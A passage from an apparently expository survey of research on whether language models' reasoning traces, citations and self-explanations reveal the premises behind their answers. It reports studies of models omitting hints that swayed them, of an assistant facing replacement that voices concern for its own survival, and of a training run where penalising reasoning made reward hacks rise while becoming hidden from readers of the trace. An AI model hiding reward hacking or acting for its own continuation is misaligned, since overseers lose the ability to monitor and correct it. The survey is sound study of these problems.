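3. A program follows the links and marks any otherwise valid step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error.

Inherited errors are common. In the 607 traces that Mukherjee and colleagues collected, o1-preview labelled 741 steps as accumulation errors and 764 as native errors.

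They report that checking steps against their premises improves error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points over giving the model the full trace and asking it to classify each step. GPT-4o, for example, went from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Some results fell outside that range, with Qwen 2.5 72B gaining 17 points on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B losing 5 on MATH.

Much of the gain from premise links comes from better detection of accumulation errors, in which a sound calculation uses a wrong number from an earlier step. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13.2% of these errors when given the full trace and 44.9% with premise links, while its score on native errors rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the links, because with the full trace the model has to recognize that a step relies on a wrong number,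 while with links a program does this. But the program can do so only because the model has identified the premises.

However, the models raised more false alarms on correct solutions. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. Extra premises may contribute. Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the more important score, because an extra premise doesn't make a step harder to verify. But if a model wrongly lists step 1 as a premise of step 2, a mistake in step 1 makes step 2 look faulty too.

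### Deleting steps from a finished trace

The links describe the written argument. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) deleted steps and asked the model for its answer again to find out which steps the answer depends on. They define a trace's minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer the model gave after the full trace, even if that answer was wrong.

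A variant of the deletion algorithm approximates it. In each round, the algorithm tries deleting each remaining step on its own, then makes the deletion that seems to do the least harm among those that keep the answer. It stops when no single deletion keeps the answer.

Chowdhury and Manocha applied this algorithm to four models, including GPT-5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. About 46% of steps were removable, which shortened the average trace from 9.9 steps to 5.3. GPT-5's traces on GSM8K shrank the most, from 9.8 steps to 3.8. On four of the datasets, the answer stayed the same in 84% of cases when the algorithm chose about 40% of the steps to remove, compared with 57% when the same share was removed at random.

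They also measured each step's necessity as the fall in the answer's log-probability when that step alone is missing. They set negative values to zero, divided by the total, and added up the three largest shares. The top three steps held 65% of the measured necessity on average, whereas an even spread over ten steps would give them 30%. (They note that this kind of score requires a model with open weights, yet they also report a figure for GPT-5, which must come from some substitute.)

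This is a leave-one-out measure, so it misses redundant steps. Chowdhury and Manocha interpret it only as the support that a step provides and no other step does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise reports that removing a single step often has no measurable effect, and its experiments remove groups of steps instead.

### Why do only 86% of cores keep the answer?

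The shortened traces gave the original answer in only 86% of cases. The figure should be 100%, because the algorithm accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the result always preserves the answer. They don't explain the gap.

Chance is one possible cause. Suppose that after some deletion the model gives its original answer in half of all runs. A single check has an even chance of passing, and if it passes, the deletion becomes permanent. When the researchers rerun the model to compute the 86%, the answer again has only an even chance of matching. The algorithm tries many deletions, so it has many opportunities to accept one by luck. The results fit this explanation, since 91% of answers survived on easy problems and 69% on hard ones, where answers are probably less stable. Another possible cause is that the checks and the final score used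 different rules for extracting the answer. Either way, about one core in seven isn't a sufficient set, and the 46% probably includes some steps that the answer needed.

One of the printed examples raises the opposite doubt, that some cores are larger than they should be. The problem is "If x + 5 = 12, what is 2x?" and the trace has four steps: a plan to isolate x, the result x = 7, a check that 7 + 5 = 12, and the conclusion 2x = 2 · 7 = 14. The reported core has two steps, presumably x = 7 and 2x = 14. But the last step alone states the answer, and any of the four models could surely solve this problem with no steps at all. Unless the example is an idealised illustration, an algorithm that stops only when deleting any remaining step would change the answer should have removed more steps.

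### Deletable steps that the model needed to write

The natural objection to all such tests is that a step can be deletable even though the model needed it to produce later ones. Step 2 of the egg problem is deletable because step 3 repeats its result, but the model may not have been able to write step 3 without it. A model that writes out its reasoning uses the text partly as memory, and once a later step has copied a number forward, the step that computed it is no longer needed.

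The objection seems right to me as a limit on what the 46% can mean, and another result supports it. When Chowdhury and Manocha gave one model's core to a different model, the second model gave the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random subsets of the same length. Deletion therefore seems to measure how much of the finished text a model needs to read to reach the answer, more than how the first model reached it. Chowdhury and Manocha make no stronger claim, and say explicitly that deleting written steps doesn't reveal a model's internal computation.

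The objection is weaker for steps near the end, since few or no steps follow them. If a model checks its answer after reaching it, no later step can have copied the check's result. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that such checks rarely change the answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them, each time by changing the format, and QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

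### Regenerating the rest of the trace

To test whether a step shaped what came after it, one has to let the model write the later steps again. The tests differ in what they hold fixed:

| Test | What stays the same | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | All the other steps, including later ones | The remaining text is not enough for the answer |
| Stop the trace after a step and force an answer | The steps up to that point | The step brings an answer within reach without further writing |
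| Cut the trace before a step and regenerate | The steps before the cut | The step steers the rest of the reasoning |

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the last two methods on a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They cut each trace at every sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations from each cut.

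In many continuations, the model simply writes the same sentence again in other words, which reveals nothing about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, according to an automatic similarity score. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr],$$

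where $T$ is the replacement sentence, $A'$ is the final answer after the replacement, and $A$ is the final answer when $S$ stays. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a sentence raises the chance of one answer from 30% to 80%, and all other runs end in a single rival answer, its importance is about 0.58 nats.

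The forced-answer test gave the highest scores to sentences that carry out calculations. Regeneration gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier one. A second, smaller model showed the same contrast.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 takes only three, so the correct answer is 19. Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance of a correct answer steadily falls. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

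A proof that the answer is 19 would cite the value 419,430 and a fact about logarithms, but not sentence 13, which is the decision to work them out. The conclusion does need the calculation, but the calculation tends to score low because a model that has started a conversion will normally finish it even if one line changes. So an accurate list of the steps that justify an answer may have little in common with an accurate list of the steps that steered the model towards it.

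These results come from 20 traces on problems that are hard but not impossible for the model. On an easy problem, almost any continuation would reach the right answer, so every sentence would score close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning, and that their method doesn't fully handle steps with several sufficient causes.

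### When removed content comes back

Redundancy is also a problem for regeneration. Suppose someone cuts the egg trace before step 2 and rejects any continuation that starts with the afternoon's sales. The model may total the morning's takings first and count the afternoon's eggs a line later. The answer is still $12, so the afternoon's sales seem unimportant.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly remove a sentence's content from a reasoning trace until it stops reappearing. They regenerate the trace from that sentence onward and find the new sentence most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut the trace there and regenerate again. The content's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears. They compute importance only from traces in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears later.

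They tested this mainly on scenarios in which an AI assistant learns that its employer is about to replace it and must decide how to respond. When they removed a sentence only once, every type of sentence looked about equally important. When they kept the sentence's content out entirely, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared within about one to four rounds of removal, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to shifting a 50% probability by two to four percentage points.

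The stricter measure introduces selection bias, because the model may have taken a different course for other reasons in traces where an idea never comes back. Some of the measured effect could be due to those reasons instead of the missing sentence.

Replacing a step with an incompatible one avoids waiting for its content to disappear. For example, one might change step 2 to "In the afternoon, it sold 20 eggs" and regenerate the rest. If the answer becomes $11.20, the model used the number in step 2. Chen and colleagues used such replacements to estimate each step's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is high when changing the step reliably makes a successful solution fail. The average was 0.41 for the original traces and 0.88 after they removed low-scoring steps. This agrees with Chowdhury and Manocha's conclusion that traces contain much dispensable text, and here the later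 steps were free to change, although the test covered only ten questions.

### Planting a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, apply replacement on a much larger scale, but to the whole reasoning rather than single steps. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They score only cases where the argument opposes the answer the model reached by itself, about 73% of the total.

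A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions. Each part of its output must support the same answer as the part before, or explain why it departs from it. The planted argument must also change the answer that the model's new reasoning supports, or its final answer, or both. Applied to the egg problem, with a planted argument that only the morning's eggs count and the answer is $7.20, the rules work out as follows:

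| What the model does next | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Continues the argument and answers $7.20 | Faithful |
| Continues the argument, then explains the flaw and answers $12 | Faithful |
| Continues the argument, then answers $12 without explanation | Unfaithful, because the output is inconsistent |
| Reasons its way to $12 without mentioning the argument | Unfaithful on both conditions |
| Points out the flaw at once and answers $12 | Unfaithful, because nothing changed |

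Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the scored cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 27.5%. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument and fewer from a lack of influence, so the 49.7% is not the share of cases in which the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the definition. Under the formula, a model fails if it openly rejects a bad argument and keeps its correct answer, which is what most people would want it to do. This makes low scores hard to interpret, especially in subjects where mistakes are easy to detect. The models were faithful in only 24.2% of cases on code and 28.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.2% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a mistake in mathematics or code must be corrected before the argument can reach a conclusion, so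 models correct it silently, while a legal question allows several defensible lines of argument.

Silent correction still helps show what an answer relied on. If the written steps lead to $7.20 but the model answers $12, the answer came from something other than those steps. It could have come from a calculation inside the network or from an unstated influence, which no list of written steps can include.

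It is less clear whether a planted argument shows how a model treats its own reasoning. In the scenarios about replacement, Macar and colleagues found that sentences from outside had much less effect on the outcome than sentences the model might have written at that point. On MATH problems, the contrast was weaker or reversed. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of its own alternatives. So this concern may matter less for the mathematical part of RFEval than for its more open-ended tasks.

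Training also affects the scores. Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo 3. The researchers argue that such rewards don't encourage a model to keep its answer consistent with its reasoning. The drop could also have occurred because training made the models better at recovering from mistakes. The benchmark lowers a model's score for recovering unless the model first follows the mistake and then explains it.

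## What models say they used, and what their internals show

The quickest way to get a list of premises is to ask the model for one. Many systems that answer from retrieved documents attach a citation to each claim, and a model can also list the facts it used or mention them in its reasoning trace. But like PROVER's proofs, such a report is a second output that may not match what produced the answer.

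### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One of the documents it was given states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the answer from there. But the model may have learned the answer in training and then cited a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output looks the same in both cases. A post-rationalized citation can also be incorrect, for example if the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

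Under this definition, a faithful citation must also be correct. Context attribution, by contrast, should point to a passage that influenced the answer even if the model misread it. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for documents to cite, so their citations can't reflect how they produced the answer.

A correct citation is enough to check that Berlin is the capital, but only a faithful one helps predict whether the answer would change if the document changed.

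### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. It writes an answer without citations and then writes it again with them. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions, and the model received five Wikipedia passages with each one. The test has three steps:

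1. The model answers the question and cites its passages.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document.

A model asked about the biggest penguin in the world might answer "Emperor penguin" and cite a document on another subject that merely ends with those two words. The document doesn't support the answer, so the citation suggests that the model is matching words.

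Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the researchers had chosen it at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is the share of planted phrases for which the model cited the altered document. They acknowledge that they tested only one model.

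Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control by measuring how often a model cites the same document when nothing has been planted in it. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites the cartoon summary instead, even though the article about Ledger is still there.

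The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, Qwen2.5-7B cited these documents somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers chose them for having a citation. The rate after planting was 79% to 90%, which is therefore not evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

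The next table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before. The other three models are search agents made by training Qwen2.5-7B further with rewards for correct final answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
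| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training made little difference. Khan and Bhuyan could have detected a change of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely. Their rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the tests differ in method as well as model. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can add the altered document without dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, and they also counted cases where the phrase did not reappear.

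A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The article about Ledger may have supplied his name both times. The planted words may also have influenced the second answer, since they repeat part of it, in which case the cartoon passage would be one of its causes. Deleting each passage in turn would help settle this, but a model that has memorized who played the Joker would give the same answer whichever passage was deleted.

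### Changing a fact in every passage

*Cited but Unused* avoids that problem by changing the fact itself. The method takes a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replaces it throughout the passages with a false one, and repeats the question. If the model gives the false date, the claim came from the passages. If it gives the original date, which no passage now contains, the claim came from memory.

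| Model | Claims from memory | Share with a citation, from memory | Share with a citation, from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages. The citations for remembered dates were all wrong, because every passage now gave a different date. When the same models used the passages, 86% to 99.5% of their citations pointed to a passage with the right value. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

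Developers often check citations with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. In this test, it distinguished claims made from memory from claims based on the passages no better than chance. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to models citing passages that agree with them when they answer from memory. That explanation works for ordinary documents, but not so well for this test, where the passages contradict the remembered date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A plain text search for the date would have caught nearly all the bad citations, so the entailment model seems to have missed the changed dates.

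The share of claims from memory also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The model gave its original answers before it saw a false date, so the sources of those answers can't have changed. The test shows whether a model falls back on memory when a passage gives an implausible date, which it could do even if it took the true date from the passage the first time.

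In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer included the date in the passage, the date the model had learned in training, and an objection that the source appeared to be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version produced one such answer, and the smaller versions produced none. These answers are more useful because they show the reader both of the conflicting premises.

### Asking for an explanation

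A model can also explain in words which facts mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument that such explanations are open to doubt because the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without separate information about how it reached those answers. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. The paper encourages research on whether self-explanations are faithful but argues that existing tests don't suit them.

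*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by changing the prompt and having the model answer and explain again. The explanation counts as faithful if the decision changed and the explanation mentions the change to the prompt, or if neither happened.

This test can also give the wrong result when facts are redundant. Suppose the original theory proves that Bob is green because he is big, and someone adds "Bob is heavy" and "Heavy people are rough", which, with the theory's other rules, give a second proof that he is green. The answer doesn't change, so if the model now mentions Bob's weight, the test marks its explanation as unfaithful, although the model may well have used both proofs.

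*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit an input so that their own prediction changes, which amounts to asking for an answer-changing set. Larger models succeed much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, and their edits overlap more with the evidence that people mark. The paper concludes that larger models are better at identifying the evidence behind their own decisions.

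Both results could be explained by the models' ability to reason logically. A model with that ability can infer that "Bob is green" stops being provable if Bob is small. If the model usually answers correctly, its own answer will usually change too, so identifying what the conclusion needs often identifies what the answer depends on. Evidence that a model has information about itself would require it to predict its own departures from the logic, such as the one in the squirrel puzzle, where RuleTaker kept its answer after a critical sentence was removed.

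*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tests whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's behaviour. Every model's explanations helped, raising the second model's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces gave similar results. The benefit grew with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

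These explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide. They may still be incomplete, because an explanation that described one strong influence would improve predictions even if it left out several others.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To measure omissions, researchers need to know of an influence in advance. They usually add a hint to a question, often one that points to a wrong answer, and find the cases where the model's answer changes to match. In those cases, the hint is a premise that the model relied on, and the share in which the model mentions it is the recall for that premise. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is an earlier study of whether written reasoning is faithful, from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

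*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The paper searched the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for references to the hint.

| | Mentioned in the final answer | Not mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5% | 11.8% |

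The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the final answer mentioned it in about 33%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports similar averages of 87.5% and 28.6% for 12 reasoning models. The gap was largest for models that almost never mentioned the hint in their final answers, such as gpt-oss-120b (93.0% of reasoning traces and no final answers), OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (89.6% and 1.3%), and MiniMax-M2.5 (93.8% and 9.2%).

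Both papers detect mentions by searching for keywords, so they probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. A trace that refers to the hint and then claims to ignore it would count as a mention, even if the hint decided the answer. Still, a reader who sees only the final answer misses an influence that the trace would usually reveal.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with models mentioning a hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked afterwards, they said in 99.4% of trials that they had noticed the hint. When told to report hints, they always did.

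This result is harder to interpret as a failure to report reliance, because the 20.7% covers hints that could have influenced the answer, whether or not they did. A model that ignored a hint has no reason to list it among its premises. Answers to the follow-up question are also weak evidence, because the question tells the model that there was a hint, and the model can find it by rereading the prompt. The perfect score after an explicit instruction does show that the model could recognise the hints it omitted.

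### When training penalises the reasoning

How often a trace mentions an influence can also change during training, as a Google analysis shows. In October 2026, Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task.

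*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

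As a rough calculation, if there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew to 126, in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, then unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty mostly failed to stop the hacks and made more of them invisible to anyone reading the trace.

This training made the trace a less complete list of the premises the model used, without a matching change in what the model relied on. The premises it still listed might all be accurate. A premise missing from a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use it, particularly if training put any pressure on what the trace contained. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

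If a task is too difficult for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results, the trace has to contain those results in some form. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, calls this the necessity argument, and adds that it doesn't show that people can understand what the trace contains. The argument also doesn't cover influences that need no written work, such as a hint that the answer is B, which a model can follow without mentioning it.

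### Activation patching

A test can examine the model's computation instead of relying on the model's own report. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs) process the information at each token. The numbers that each head or block outputs are its activations.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, then repeats the second run with one part's activations replaced by those from the first. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the part carries information that matters to the difference. With $d$ as the model's preference for one output over the other, the usual score is

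$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{second}}}{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{second}}}.$$

Suppose the preference for adding a citation is 4 with a relevant document and −2 with an irrelevant one. If copying one head's activations from the first run into the second raises the preference to 1, that head alone restores half of the difference, and the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour persists without the head's normal activations.

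Unlike deletion, patching can change what one part of the network receives while the text stays complete. This could help distinguish the two models described earlier that give the same label after every deletion, one of which considers Bob's weight only if he isn't big. An experimenter could, in principle, trace the information about his weight to find out whether it reaches the parts that decide the answer.

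### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied patching to citations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They measured whether the model preferred to open a citation or end the sentence after its answer.

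The clearest signal came from the name "Uganda", which appears in both the document and the question. Early in the network, a feed-forward block processes the name in the document, and information from it passes to the name in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. Middle layers then combine this signal with others. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single head could restore more than about 30% of it, so the decision seems to require several conditions at once.

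The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences on the citation, as one might expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely by matching names, and that this process may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

The experiment may overstate the role of names, however. The irrelevant documents state the same kind of fact about something else, so matching the name in the question is enough to decide which documents to cite. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test, since a model that only matches names would cite it anyway. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the claim that the two processes are separate remains a hypothesis.

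They also strengthened or weakened the parts they had identified. Multiplying the outputs of one set by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But across the full set of questions, strengthening the parts increased both correct and unwarranted citations, so they seem to control how readily the model cites rather than how faithfully. On HotpotQA, where a correct citation must name all the required documents and no others, the same adjustment raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%.

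### Which heads choose premises and rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of models as they wrote proofs. Each puzzle represents facts as letters and gives rules for deriving one letter from others. The prompt contains worked examples, and the model writes each inference in a fixed format. They tested five models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

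In each inference, the models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in a fact or rule and so require different choices. They then patched attention heads at the token just before the choice.

About 3% of attention heads were enough to account for most of each decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 30 of 1,024 heads, with a separate but partly overlapping set for each decision. Across the models, patching the top 3% restored nearly all the difference between the two prompts for premise and rule choices, and roughly 60% to 85% for the decision to stop adding premises. The results were similar when the models wrote their reasoning in ordinary language.

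The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and the work is spread much more widely among them. Patching the top ones usually restored less, and corrupting them did less damage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that several heads carry the same information, so others can make up for the loss of one. If so, testing one head at a time can miss them, just as leave-one-out removal misses redundant premises.

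To test whether the heads matter for whole problems, Nguyen and colleagues combined the most important heads for the three decisions, about 3% of all heads, and set their outputs to zero. On the letter puzzles, the share of correct inference steps fell to nearly zero in every model, while removing random heads did far less harm. The accuracy of the model phi-4 also fell to 41.0% on ProofWriter and 35.0% on ProntoQA, a similar set of puzzles. The researchers describe both results as close to guessing. The models often kept to the proof format but wrote wrong steps.

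The same change reduced accuracy less on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the drop was not negligible, so these heads also have other functions. Setting a head's output to zero, like deleting half the words of a text, can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that disruption.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the heads for choosing rules tend to come in earlier layers than those for deciding to stop adding premises, although the written proof gives the premises first. A head's layer doesn't show when in the proof its decision happens, because the model writes the premises and the rule at different tokens, and each token goes through all the layers. The finding therefore doesn't imply that the model chooses the rule before the premises.

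This is more direct evidence about how models select premises than a written proof can give, but it comes from models with at most 30 billion parameters and puzzles with an explicit logical structure. The evidence covers only attention heads, which may be linked through other parts of the model that the researchers did not isolate. Knowing which heads select a premise also doesn't show which premises a particular answer relied on. That would require tracing each fact from the prompt to the final answer, which neither study of internals has done.

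## Whether a list of facts explains an answer

Clark and colleagues described finding the sentences that RuleTaker's answers depend on as a "first step towards having a model create an explanation". They don't spell out an argument for the claim, but it seems to run roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of an answer must give the facts that the answer rests on.
2. Tests can find those facts.
3. A reader who has those facts can see why the answer follows.
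4. So the facts that the tests find explain the answer, or begin to.

Explaining an answer can mean explaining why Bob is green, which is a question about the theory, or why the model answered "green", which is a question about the model. Step 2 concerns the model, because removal tests find what its output depends on. Step 3 concerns the theory, because seeing that an answer follows from the premises requires working through the logic. The steps work together only when the model relies on the same premises that the conclusion needs. RuleTaker did not rely on those premises in the squirrel puzzle, and the always-green model never does.

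Step 2 also has known limits. Removing facts one at a time misses redundant ones, removing text doesn't remove knowledge stored in the model's weights, and a model may cite passages it didn't use. Even if the tests were perfect, steps 1 and 3 would still need justification.

### Which facts does an explanation need?

Research on how people explain things to each other casts doubt on step 1. In the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller argues that people ask for explanations with a particular alternative in mind, and rarely expect the complete cause of an event. *Explainable AI* (2017) phrases such questions as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. The person often leaves Q unstated.

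Suppose someone asks why Bob is green. If they want to know why Bob is green and Dave isn't, the answer is "Bob is big", because both rules apply to Dave too but nothing in the theory makes him big. If they expected big people to be smooth, the answer is "Big people are rough". Each premise of the proof can be the whole answer to one version of the question and unnecessary for another.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A leave-one-out list can fail this condition even when it is accurate. In the theory where Bob is both big and heavy, the list contains only "Rough people are green". This rule applies to both Bob and Dave, so it can't explain the difference between them. The explanation is that Bob is big and heavy while Dave is neither, and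 those two facts about Bob form an answer-changing set.

RuleTaker has only two labels, "true" and "false". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that with two possible outcomes, explaining the difference between them is hard to distinguish from finding a minimal change to the input that would switch them. An answer-changing set is therefore a reasonable reply to "Why true rather than false?" On this view, each sentence on a leave-one-out list is a complete explanation by itself.

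*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the philosopher Ruben's doubt that all causal explanations are contrastive, and his view that traditional theories could accommodate the contrast anyway. Whether or not he is right, a weaker version of step 1 still holds, in which an explanation must draw on the facts the answer depends on but need not give them all. A complete list then supplies the facts to choose from, but choosing well also requires knowing what the reader expected, which the list doesn't include.

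Miller's review also reports that statistical generalisations make unsatisfying explanations unless something explains the generalisation itself. For example, the BERT puzzle-solver that Zhang and colleagues trained apparently exploited the fact that statements are more often provable when a puzzle has more rules. "The puzzle has many rules" might be an accurate account of one of its answers, but a reader would still want to know why the number of rules mattered. The reason is how the researchers generated the training data, which no list of premises from the puzzle could include.

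### Seven facts in the wrong order

Against step 3, Tafjord and colleagues object that methods for marking the sentences behind a decision don't explain why those sentences led to the answer. A long proof makes the problem plain. These are the premises of a depth-5 proof that Erin is kind, in random order:

- If someone is quiet and young then they are cold.
- Erin is round.
- Cold people are kind.
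- Blue people are young.
- If someone is young and round then they are rough.
- Erin is blue.
- Rough people are quiet.

All seven sentences are critical, so this list would get perfect scores for precision, recall and exact match, but few readers will see at a glance why Erin is kind. Erin is blue, so she is young. She is young and round, so she is rough, and therefore quiet. She is quiet and young, so she is cold, and therefore kind. The list omits the four intermediate conclusions and doesn't show that the proof uses "Erin is young" twice.

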